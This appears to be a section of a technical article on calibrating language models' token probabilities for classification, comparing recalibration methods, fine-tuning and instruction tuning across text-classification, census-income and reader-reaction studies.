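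Most of that loss must come from the errors. When Qwen picks the correct category, that category has the highest of 14 probabilities, so its probability is at least 1/14 and the loss is at most 2.6 nats. The 36 percent of articles that Qwen labels wrongly must therefore have an average loss between 11 and 16 nats, which corresponds to a probability for the true category between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

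The same probabilities look much better under the Brier score, which limits the penalty for any single error. Llama's normalised Brier score is 0.77 on DBPedia and 0.93 on AGNews, better than the class frequencies on both datasets. On Banking77 it is 1.37, and Llama does worse than the class frequencies by either measure.

The prompts may account for some of the failure. Only the SST-2 instruction names the possible answers. The Banking77 instruction is "Classify the intent of the question input by the user", and it does not list the 77 intent labels. A model can process a complaint about a missing card correctly and still give "Card arrival" a tiny probability, because it gives more probability to other wordings of the same intent. Estienne and colleagues did not test prompts that list every label, so it is unclear how much listing them would help.

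### Labels that a model favours whatever the text

A model can favour one label before it has any text to classify. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with GPT-3. The prompt contained one negative and one positive film review, both labelled, followed by "N/A" in place of the review to classify. Since "N/A" expresses no opinion, each label should get a probability of 0.5, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618.

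Part of this preference came from the examples in the prompt. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that were frequent among the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt. Reversing the order of two examples lowered the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 from 88.5 to 51.3 percent. The label words also mattered. DBPedia has equal numbers of articles in each class, yet GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to predict labels whose names are more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 14 labels.

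These preferences mostly shift all the scores in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, many negative reviews got a probability of "Positive" above 0.5, the usual threshold, and were misclassified. Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.68 would have given 94 percent accuracy, so the scores already separated the two classes well.

Finding that threshold directly requires labelled reviews, but contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed, estimates the correction without them. It divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets for an input without content, then picks the label with the largest result. If a review gets 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative", dividing by the "N/A" probabilities above gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the label changes to "Negative".

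With no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 43.9 to 73.9 percent on AGNews and from 22.0 to 59.7 percent on DBPedia. It made little difference where accuracy was already high. On SST-2 with eight examples, accuracy went from 95.6 to 95.3 percent. The researchers used "calibration" to mean correcting a bias, much like zeroing a scale. They measured accuracy, so their results don't show whether the adjusted probabilities match observed frequencies.

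An input without content can itself favour one label. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes this problem for tasks that compare two texts, such as judging whether a sentence answers a question. When both texts are "N/A", the model leans towards "entailment", apparently because they are identical. Dividing by those probabilities would add a bias instead of removing one.

Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, used real texts from the task instead, without their labels. Let mₖ be the model's average token probability for class k over these texts, and πₖ the actual share of class k. The adjusted probability is

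P′(k | x) = P(k | x) (πₖ/mₖ) / Σⱼ P(j | x) (πⱼ/mⱼ)

A user who does not know the class shares can assume that all classes are equally common. Suppose a model gives "book" an average probability of 0.22 and "artist" an average of 0.02, when the actual share of each is 0.07. For an article about a painter, it gives "book" 0.50 and "artist" 0.30. The adjustment multiplies the "book" probability by 0.32 and the "artist" probability by 3.5, which gives 0.16 and 1.05 before rescaling, so "artist" becomes more than six times as probable as "book".

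Multiplying a probability by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so this method adds one shift per class. The best shifts minimise cross-entropy on labelled data. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the shift for class k is the average adjusted probability of class k minus that class's share of the data, so at the minimum the two are equal for every class. This condition depends on the labels only through the class shares, so someone who knows the shares can find the best shifts from unlabelled texts. The formula above comes close in a single step, and repeating the adjustment until the averages match the class shares gives the exact shifts.

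In tests with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adjusting the probabilities using as few as 10 unlabelled texts lowered the error rate on three of four datasets. On the fourth, DBPedia, the adjustment made the labels less accurate when the researchers estimated the shares of its 14 classes from fewer than 80 examples, and assuming equal shares worked better. With 600 texts, the method beat contextual calibration throughout. Every prompt except the one for SST-2 listed the labels, but the unadjusted model's normalised cross-entropy was still close to or above 1 in most cases.

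### Scaling and shifting the log probabilities

With labelled examples, a user can fit a multiplier as well as shifts. Let qₖ be the token probability of class k. Recalibration computes a new score sₖ for each class from the logarithms of these probabilities and applies the softmax function again:

q′ₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The methods differ in how they compute the score.

| Method | Score sₖ | Numbers to fit with 77 classes |
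|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | α ln qₖ | 1 |
| Shifts only | ln qₖ + βₖ | 77 |
| One multiplier and shifts | α ln qₖ + βₖ | 78 |
| Vector scaling | αₖ ln qₖ + βₖ | 154 |
| Matrix scaling | Σⱼ Aₖⱼ ln qⱼ + βₖ | 6,006 |

In each case the user chooses the numbers that minimise cross-entropy on the labelled examples, and the language model itself stays as it is. With two classes, one multiplier and shifts amounts to Platt scaling, which replaces the log-odds z with az + b:

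P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made temperature scaling popular, writing it as division by a temperature T = 1/α. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used the multiplier α in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. A fitted value below 1 meant that the probabilities "vary too much", which is overconfidence.

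Temperature scaling cannot change a label, because it multiplies all the log probabilities by the same positive number, which keeps them in order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other method of this linear kind always preserves labels. Platt scaling can change labels because it also adds a shift b. The label is positive when az + b is above 0, so the threshold moves from z = 0 to z = −b/a. The threshold of 0.68 for GPT-3's film reviews corresponds to log-odds of 0.75, so shifting the log-odds by −0.75 and keeping the threshold at 0.5 would have produced the same labels.

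The worked example above included a classifier that always gives its chosen label 0.9 and is right for 900 of 1,000 items. Suppose a preference for the word "positive" adds 3 to all its log-odds. Where it used to give "positive" 0.9 it now gives 0.994, and where it gave 0.1 it now gives 0.69, so it labels everything positive. The best temperature and the best shift have very different effects:

| | Accuracy | Cross-entropy (nats) | Normalised cross-entropy |
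|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.5 | 0.809 | 1.17 |
| Temperature scaling (α = 0.30) | 0.5 | 0.572 | 0.82 |
| Shift of −3 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.47 |

Temperature scaling can reduce the cross-entropy from false positives only by moving every probability towards 0.5, including those for correctly classified examples. Adding a constant to the log-odds instead removes the bias towards the positive label and keeps the rest of the information in the scores.

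Estienne and colleagues found the same order in their 2026 experiments. Llama's cross-entropy was clearly higher with temperature scaling than with one multiplier and shifts, and shifts alone came in between. A method that computes a separate temperature for each text also did much worse than one multiplier with shifts. On Banking77, fitting one multiplier and shifts on 154 labelled questions, two per intent on average, cut Qwen's normalised cross-entropy from 3.62 to 0.69 and raised its accuracy from about 15 to 36 percent.

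Llama's results on SST-2 were an exception. Its normalised cross-entropy was still 0.80 after fitting on 32 reviews and 0.78 after 512, and its error rate hardly changed. With two classes, a shift and a positive multiplier leave the reviews in the same order, so they cannot help if the scores do not separate good reviews from bad ones.

Temperature scaling worked better for Guo and colleagues, who found it as good as or better than more flexible methods on most of their tasks. For an image classifier with 100 classes, it reduced ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, while matrix scaling overfitted and raised it to 25.5 percent. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it gained nothing over temperature scaling. Their networks had trained on labelled examples of the classes they predicted, and could learn how common each class was. A prompted model without that training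 gets its implicit class frequencies from general text and the prompt. Correcting them requires shifting the scores of individual classes.

### Why fine-tuning improves labels and worsens probabilities

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on labelled examples. Estienne and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The table below gives the normalised error rate and then the normalised cross-entropy for Llama, with the smallest sets of labelled examples they tried. Each figure is the median over several random draws of those examples.

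| Dataset and labelled examples | Unadapted | One multiplier and shifts | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 32 | 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.18 / 0.60 |
| AGNews, 32 | 0.60 / 1.49 | 0.41 / 0.57 | 0.17 / 0.46 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
| DBPedia, 56 | 0.58 / 2.01 | 0.32 / 0.38 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 80 | 0.61 / 1.09 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
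| Banking77, 154 | 0.88 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.46 / 1.05 | 0.46 / 0.50 |

On SST-2, fine-tuning on 32 reviews raised accuracy from about 73 to 91 percent, but it also raised the cross-entropy to that of predicting the class frequencies. On Banking77 and 20 Newsgroups, fine-tuning gave more accurate labels than one multiplier and shifts did, but much worse probabilities.

The cause is overfitting. Training minimises cross-entropy on the labelled examples, and after enough steps the model labels all of them correctly. It can then lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. For example, doubling the log-odds raises a probability of 0.9 for the correct label to 0.988 and cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.012. But the model mislabels some new texts, and where the correct label had a probability of 0.1, the same doubling raises the loss from 2.30 to 4.41.

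Guo and colleagues observed this while training an image classifier. Late in training, its cross-entropy on test images got worse while its error rate still fell from 29 to 27 percent, so a developer who watched only accuracy would let the training continue.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Bayesian-LoRA*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a small version of WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two possible answers to each question. The model was right 68 percent of the time, but its cross-entropy was 2.75 nats, about four times the 0.693 that comes from giving both answers equal probability. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.68 nats, just below that baseline. Assigning a probability of 0.68 to every answer the model chose would have given about 0.63 nats, so even the rescaled probabilities were worse than a constant confidence.

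Stopping the training early limits the overconfidence but somewhat reduces accuracy. Full training on 512 SST-2 reviews gave Llama a normalised error rate of 0.15 and a normalised cross-entropy of 0.68. Early stopping gave 0.17 and 0.43. Full training followed by temperature scaling gave 0.15 and 0.33, better than early stopping on both measures.

### Fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling

The temperature has to come from examples the model has not trained on. On its own training examples a fine-tuned model is right and almost certain, so there is no overconfidence to correct, and Estienne and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on them changed nothing. Setting some examples aside for good solves that problem but leaves fewer for fine-tuning. Their procedure avoids this by fine-tuning twice:

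1. Fine-tune the model on 70 percent of the labelled examples until the training loss stops falling.
2. Compute this model's token probabilities for the other 30 percent, and fit the temperature on them.
3. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it on all the examples.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the probabilities of the model from step 3.

The procedure assumes that the two fine-tuned models are about equally overconfident. The labelled examples can't be used to check this, because the final model has trained on all of them, but the test set results suggest that the assumption holds well enough. Applying a temperature does not change which labels the final model predicts.

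Temperature scaling did better than the methods with shifts after fine-tuning, but worse with the unadapted models. Estienne and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning corrects the implicit class frequencies, so only overconfidence remains to be corrected. In this respect, a fine-tuned language model resembles the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues.

### How much labelled data the repair needs

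When labels are scarce, recalibration alone does nearly as well as fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling on the two tasks with the most classes, 20 Newsgroups and Banking77, but not on DBPedia. With 154 labelled bank questions, recalibrating with one multiplier and a shift for each class brings Llama's normalised cross-entropy to 0.60, compared with 0.50 for fine-tuning and temperature scaling. With 2,464 questions, the figures are 0.48 and 0.11. Recalibration fits only 78 numbers, so more data soon stops helping, whereas fine-tuning keeps improving the predicted labels. Fine-tuning also reduces the gap between the models. With 2,464 questions, Qwen, which has seven times as many parameters as Llama, reaches 0.10.

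Adapting an already good model with very few labelled examples can worsen its cross-entropy. Qwen's normalised cross-entropy on SST-2 was 0.32 before any adaptation. With 32 labelled reviews, it rose to 0.43 after fitting one multiplier and shifts, to 0.45 after fine-tuning and to 0.53 after the full procedure. These results contradict Estienne and colleagues' statement that their full procedure gave the best results of all adaptation methods in every combination of dataset and size. With 512 reviews, the full procedure lowered the cross-entropy to 0.20.

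A theorem by Mattei and Loureiro suggests why. If a model labels every calibration example correctly, a larger multiplier always lowers the cross-entropy on those examples, so the fit pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. The procedure fits its temperature on 30 percent of the 32 reviews, or about 10. A model that is wrong 5.5 percent of the time has a 57 percent chance of making no errors on 10 reviews. When that happens, the fitted probabilities are too extreme for the model's actual error rate.

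Mattei and Loureiro suggest either adding a mild penalty or forbidding multipliers above 1, so that recalibration can never make a model more confident. Estienne and colleagues tried a penalty that favours less extreme probabilities. For temperature scaling after fine-tuning, the penalty helped Llama in only one case, again SST-2 with 32 reviews.

Scarce data can also cause an infinite loss. In the 2023 experiments, Estienne and colleagues could not compute the cross-entropy for some DBPedia runs with 40 labelled examples, because some of the 14 classes did not occur in the examples and recalibration had given them a probability of zero.

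### Other prompts, domains and models

Estienne and colleagues used the same prompt and the same source of texts to fit and test every method. They expect the probabilities to get worse if either changes. The GPT-3 results support this for the prompt, since reordering two examples changed the relative probabilities the model gave the labels. Anyone who edits a prompt should therefore fit the shifts again.

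In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin and colleagues adapted Llama 2 to OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then tested it on law questions with four possible answers. Temperature scaling lowered the cross-entropy on the law questions from 2.12 to 1.65 nats, but giving each answer a probability of 0.25 would have scored 1.39. After temperature scaling, ECE was 7 percent on the science questions and 23 percent on law. The paper's own method, which learns a distribution over the additional parameters instead of a single value for each, had a cross-entropy of 1.42 on law. On WinoGrande, its cross-entropy was higher than that of temperature scaling.

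A change in class frequencies is easier to handle. If a fault at the bank doubles the share of questions about declined cards but customers word them as before, the bank can correct the calibrated probabilities without any new labels. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Estienne and colleagues used two small models in the 2026 experiments so that they could feasibly run a large number of them, and they say their conclusions need testing on more models. Far more capable models now exist. These should make fewer labelling errors, but their probabilities may not be better. On DBPedia, Qwen labelled more accurately than Llama but gave worse probabilities. Outside researchers often can't test the most capable models this way because they can't get the token probabilities of every label, which both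 recalibration and fine-tuning as described here require.

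## Income prediction from census records: hedged base models and extreme tuned models

In 2024, Cruz and colleagues tested whether language models can express uncertainty about a person's income when the prompt does not determine it. They used records from the 2018 American Community Survey, each describing an employed US resident over 16 by ten facts: age, sex, race, place of birth, education, marital status, position in the household, occupation, type of employer and weekly working hours. They listed these facts in the prompt in short sentences and asked the model whether the person earned more or less than 50,000 dollars.

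Cruz and colleagues gave 17 models the same 160,000 records, 37 percent of which describe someone above the income threshold. Eight are base models, eight are their instruction-tuned versions, and the last is GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI offers only in tuned form. None got labelled examples. For comparison, the researchers trained two conventional statistical models on 1.5 million other records. One was logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each fact to get the log-odds, and the other was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

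| | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for a number | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.37 for everyone | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 |

With the multiple-choice prompt, GPT-4o mini labels as many people correctly as logistic regression does, and it is better at telling high earners from low earners. But its Brier score is much worse, and slightly worse than the score from giving everyone a probability of 0.37. A classifier that reports only 0 and 1 has a Brier score equal to its error rate, because the squared error is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each correct one. GPT-4o mini has an error rate of 0.26 and a Brier score of 0.24, which suggests that it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most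 of the people it got wrong. When prompted for a number instead, it had a Brier score of 0.16, better than that of logistic regression.

### What these scores imply about cross-entropy

Cruz and colleagues report Brier scores and ECE, but not cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can't be calculated exactly from those scores, because it depends on how close to zero the true class's lowest probabilities are. But accuracy and Brier score together set a minimum, which for two classes, an error rate e and a Brier score B is about 2.77B − 0.17e nats over the range that covers most of these models. Cross-entropy equals this minimum if the true class gets a probability of 0.24 in every error, and either 1 or just over 0.5 in every correct answer.

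Predicting a probability of 0.37 for everyone, which matches the class frequencies, gives a cross-entropy of 0.659 nats. GPT-4o mini's published figures are consistent with a cross-entropy as low as 0.62 nats, so they do not prove that it did worse than this baseline. If we assume, more realistically, that the model was equally confident in every label, its accuracy and Brier score imply a confidence of 0.96 and a cross-entropy of about 0.86 nats, or 1.3 times the baseline.

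For four of the tuned models, both sizes of Llama 3 and both sizes of Gemma, the minimum possible cross-entropy is above 0.659 nats, even allowing for rounding in the published figures. Llama 3 70B ranks people as well as any model in the study except XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.86, but its cross-entropy must be at least 0.68 nats. The published figures don't imply a cross-entropy above 0.659 nats for any base model.

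### Base models near 0.5, tuned models near 0 and 1

Every base model's scores cluster narrowly around 0.5, while the tuned versions often give scores near 0 or 1. Each cell in the table below lists the base model's figure first and the tuned model's second, both with the multiple-choice prompt.

| Model | AUC | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
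| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.20 / 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
| Yi 34B | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.72 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.59 |
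| Gemma 2B | 0.62 / 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.37 | 0.14 / 0.63 | 0.25 / 0.63 |

Llama 3 70B is the clearest case, because tuning left its AUC and accuracy almost unchanged. The base version was underconfident, with an average confidence in its chosen label of about 0.63, 7 points below its accuracy. The tuned version was overconfident, with an average of about 0.91, 22 points above its accuracy. If each version gave every chosen label its average confidence, the cross-entropy would be about 0.62 nats for the base version and 0.81 for the tuned one, so the tuned version's overconfidence would add more to the loss than the base version's underconfidence.

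Tuning worsened ECE in six of the eight pairs and the Brier score in five. The tuned Gemma models had the worst scores, and they labelled almost everyone a high earner with high confidence.

Extreme scores would be justified if the ten facts were enough to predict income with near certainty. To check this, Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added two facts at a time. Birthplace and race are weak predictors of income, so calibrated probabilities based on them would stay fairly close to 0.37. Both the base and tuned models gave less extreme scores when they had fewer facts, but the standard deviation of the base model's scores was never above 0.06, while the tuned model's ranged from 0.16 to 0.41.

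If scores are calibrated and a share p of cases is positive, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p) minus their Brier score. For XGBoost with all ten facts, the variance is 0.233 − 0.13, so the standard deviation is about 0.32. By that standard, the base model's scores vary far too little, and the tuned model's scores vary too much at the top of its range.

The tuned models' overconfidence is clearer on a harder census task. When predicting whether a person had moved in the past year, GPT-4o mini had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than chance. Its accuracy was 73 percent, the same as always giving the more common answer. Its Brier score of 0.26 was almost equal to its error rate of 0.27, so it must have given probabilities close to 0 or 1 for almost everyone.

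Part of the base models' clustering may come from the way Cruz and colleagues averaged over the two answer orders. Suppose the facts favour "above" by log-odds of 1 (a probability of 0.73), but the model also favours whichever answer comes first by log-odds of 3. It then gives "above" a probability of 0.98 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second, for an average of 0.55. Averaging removes the preference for a position, but it also squeezes the probabilities into a narrow range around 0.5.

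### How bad scaling lowers accuracy

Rescaling the probabilities changes the predicted labels if any scores cross the 0.5 threshold. The base version of Llama 3 8B has an AUC of 0.81, higher than logistic regression, but an accuracy of 0.38. Labelling everyone a high earner would give an accuracy of 0.37, so nearly all the model's scores must have been above 0.5. When scores are clustered in a range a few hundredths wide, shifting them by a few hundredths is enough to put them all on the same side of the threshold.

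The accuracy lost to bad scaling can be estimated roughly by assuming that the scores of high earners and low earners form two bell curves of equal width. The AUC then determines how far apart the curves are, and the 37 percent share of high earners determines the best threshold. For logistic regression and XGBoost, this method predicts accuracies of 0.74 and 0.83, close to the actual 0.74 and 0.82. For Llama 3 8B it predicts 0.75, about twice what the model achieved at the fixed threshold of 0.5. For GPT-4o mini it predicts 0.78, compared with an actual 0.74, so bad scaling probably explains its tie with logistic regression.

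Every language model with at least 8 billion parameters had a higher AUC than logistic regression, but only the three tuned Mistral and Mixtral models had a higher accuracy. The software that Cruz and colleagues published can fit a new threshold on labelled records, which would correct the predicted labels without changing the probabilities.

### Asking for a number

The numeric prompt lowered ECE on the income task for eight of the nine tuned models, all except Yi 34B. Among base models, ECE fell for five and rose for three. The direction of the errors also changed, with base models now the more overconfident group and the tuned models' average confidence about equal to their accuracy.

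Ranking became slightly worse on four of the five census tasks, including income. Token probabilities can take almost any value, but the models wrote only a few different numbers, so many people got the same score. A tie lowers the AUC when the token probabilities would have ranked the two people correctly.

With the numeric prompt, GPT-4o mini was better calibrated on income than on the other tasks. Its ECE was 0.05 for income, 0.10 for public health insurance, 0.15 for long commutes, 0.22 for moving home and 0.23 for employment. At least one language model was well calibrated on each task, but not always the same one. Cruz and colleagues conclude that users will probably always need some labelled data to check the scores, which weakens the argument for using a language model when no labels are available.

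### Why further training pushes probabilities outward

The contrast between base and tuned models was already known from questions with settled answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's calibration on part of MMLU before and after post-training. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched how often that answer was correct. Calibration was significantly worse afterwards, even though the two versions performed equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Comparing their accuracy would therefore not have revealed the change.

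The further training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes overconfidence to the change in training objective. A base model is trained to minimise the cross-entropy of the next token, which is a proper score, so the best probability for a continuation is its frequency. Reinforcement learning instead maximises expected reward, which concentrates probability on the replies with the highest reward.

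Take people with identical census entries, 63 percent of whom earn less than 50,000 dollars. Suppose the model answers "below" with probability r and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is right. Its expected reward is

0.63r + 0.37(1 − r) = 0.37 + 0.26r

which is highest at r = 1. Always giving the likelier answer earns the most reward, and certainty is the way to always give it. Nothing in the reward favours reporting 0.63.

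Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which stops the probability short of 1. Let b be the original probability of "below" and β the weight of the penalty, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best r then satisfies

ln(r/(1 − r)) = ln(b/(1 − b)) + 0.26/β

If b is 0.63 and β is 0.1, the log-odds rise from 0.53 to 3.13, and r becomes 0.96. A model that started out calibrated then assigns a probability of 96 percent to an outcome that occurs 63 percent of the time. The example is simplified, because real rewards depend on whole replies and seldom on income questions, but it shows that training can produce overconfidence even if every reward is accurate.

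The rewards used in practice can make overconfidence worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites research in which reward models gave higher scores to confident replies whether or not they were correct. The paper also points to benchmarks that score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better policy.

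*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares Mistral 7B at three stages, which helps to separate the effects of different kinds of training. The base version and a version trained to imitate sample replies were better calibrated than a third version, which had gone through direct preference optimisation. That method raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, and its objective is not a proper score. The comparison used answer frequencies, so the overconfidence also affects which answers the model gives when sampled.

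Training a model to imitate sample replies can still harm its calibration, however. This training uses a proper score, but the score rewards calibration only on the kind of text in the training set. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence on MMLU in several instruction-tuned models, whatever instruction dataset their developers had used. The paper attributes this to differences between the test questions and the training examples, which mean that a model can fit the examples well and still give poor probabilities on the test.

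The chat format affects calibration less than tuning does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of recent base and tuned models on MMLU, running each tuned model with and without the markers that separate a user's messages from its own. Without the markers, the tuned models were on average 3.7 points more accurate than the base models, but their ECE was 0.193, compared with 0.062 for the base models. Adding the markers raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE to 0.220. The smaller Gemma 3 model changed most, with its accuracy rising from 49 to 58 percent and its ECE from 0.06 to 0.42.

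The researchers also showed the tuned models a question with an answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the token probability of "true". This probability was 16 points higher on average when the answer was in the model's own turn than when the same answer was in the user's. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by 0.098 on average, with no retraining. When the researchers asked for percentages instead, the tuned models were again worse calibrated than the base models, contrary to what one would expect from the census results.

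Even after further training, a model that knows more can be better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right on 93 percent of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 percent of answers with a similar probability. A better model can justify high confidence on questions like these by getting more of them right, but not on the income task, where the facts in the prompt do not determine the answer.

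### Errors in one direction

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) applied the multiple-choice method to 31 datasets, including the census tasks and others from medicine, finance and transport, and tested four tuned models on up to 1,000 records from each dataset. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, so poor calibration is not limited to census data.

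Many of the reliability curves in this study, though, lay entirely above or entirely below the diagonal, whereas an overconfident model's curve crosses it. On those tasks, the model's probabilities were too low for nearly everyone or too high for nearly everyone, even where it ranked people well. Ren and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier account of overconfidence, but they tested no base models, so they could not determine whether tuning caused the errors.

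The two kinds of error can occur together. Platt scaling can then correct both, but temperature scaling would leave the one-sided error because it has no shift term.

Adding the same constant to everyone's log-odds may not be enough either, because it can correct the average score while leaving most of a gap between groups. In the census study, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people an average of 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. For the tuned Yi 34B, the gap was 0.13.

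Ren and colleagues found that predictions closer to 0 or 1 tended to be more accurate, especially on tasks where the model ranked people well. They then added 285 tasks by asking the models to predict other columns of the same datasets. On tasks where GPT-4o mini's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, its average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 across all tasks. Scores clustered near 0 and 1 therefore suggest that this model ranks well on a task, though they don't justify treating the scores as probabilities.

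### When tuning improves calibration

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured calibration on 500 requests to a voice assistant, each with one of 60 intents such as "alarm query". Eight base models had a tuned counterpart. Their Brier score is the squared difference between the model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

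| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Brier score, base | Brier score, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 | 0.189 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.220 | 0.085 | 0.228 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.173 | 0.066 | 0.153 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.157 | 0.179 | 0.153 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.380 | 0.448 | 0.324 | 0.370 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.396 | 0.329 | 0.316 | 0.305 |
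| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 | 0.188 | 0.251 |

Tuning worsened ECE in five pairs and improved it in three, and Ganesh and colleagues conclude that tuning does not generally harm calibration. However, the Brier score worsened in six pairs. The two measures disagree only on Qwen2.5 7B, whose ECE fell by more than half while its accuracy on these requests fell from 69 to 62 percent.

In this study, confidence is the probability of the whole answer a model wrote, rather than a token probability in the sense used so far. The models answered freely, and the researchers did not rescale the probabilities over the 60 labels. Longer labels therefore tend to get lower probabilities, as do intents that the model could word in several ways. With 500 requests, some of the smaller differences, such as the one for Llama 3.2 1B, may be noise.

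The improvements are still consistent with tuning pushing probabilities toward 0 and 1. If a base model is underconfident, a moderate shift improves its calibration, and only a larger one makes it overconfident. This may have happened to Yi 34B on the income task, where ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.19. ECE does not record the direction of an error, so the voice assistant figures cannot confirm this explanation. Across the census study, the MMLU study and this one, ECE rose in 17 of 22 comparisons. Tuning is therefore more likely to worsen calibration than improve it, but anyone choosing between two particular models has to measure their calibration.

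### Predicting likes, before and after training on the task

In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested newer tuned models on another outcome that the prompt does not determine: whether a reader of the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu would like or dislike another reader's comment. The models saw between 3 and 72 of a reader's earlier reactions and predicted the next one. The simple baseline was the share of likes among the same reader's earlier reactions.

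| | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's earlier share of likes | 0.590 | 0.549 | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.491 | 0.613 | 0.281 | 0.165 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.536 | 0.587 | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 3B, trained on the task | 0.709 | 0.760 | 0.188 | 0.009 |
| Ministral 3 8B, trained on the task | 0.758 | 0.825 | 0.162 | 0.006 |

Before training on the task, both models had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for always predicting 0.5. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one but worse calibrated. Its average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, so confidence was little help in identifying its errors.

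Schwager and colleagues do not report cross-entropy either, but those two averages set a minimum. Since −ln q is a convex function, its average cannot be lower than its value at the average q. The 8B model's cross-entropy must therefore be at least

−0.536 ln 0.749 − 0.464 ln(1 − 0.720) = 0.75 nats

A coin toss scores 0.693, and always reporting the 61 percent share of likes in the data would score about 0.67.

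Training on 57,185 reactions from other readers reduced the 8B model's ECE from 0.200 to 0.006 and raised its accuracy by 22 points. In the text classification experiments, fine-tuning on a few dozen examples often made the probabilities worse because the models overfitted. The amount of data and the number of passes probably explain the difference. Schwager and colleagues trained on a much larger set in a single pass. Each reaction was new to the model, so unjustified confidence raised the training loss instead of lowering it.

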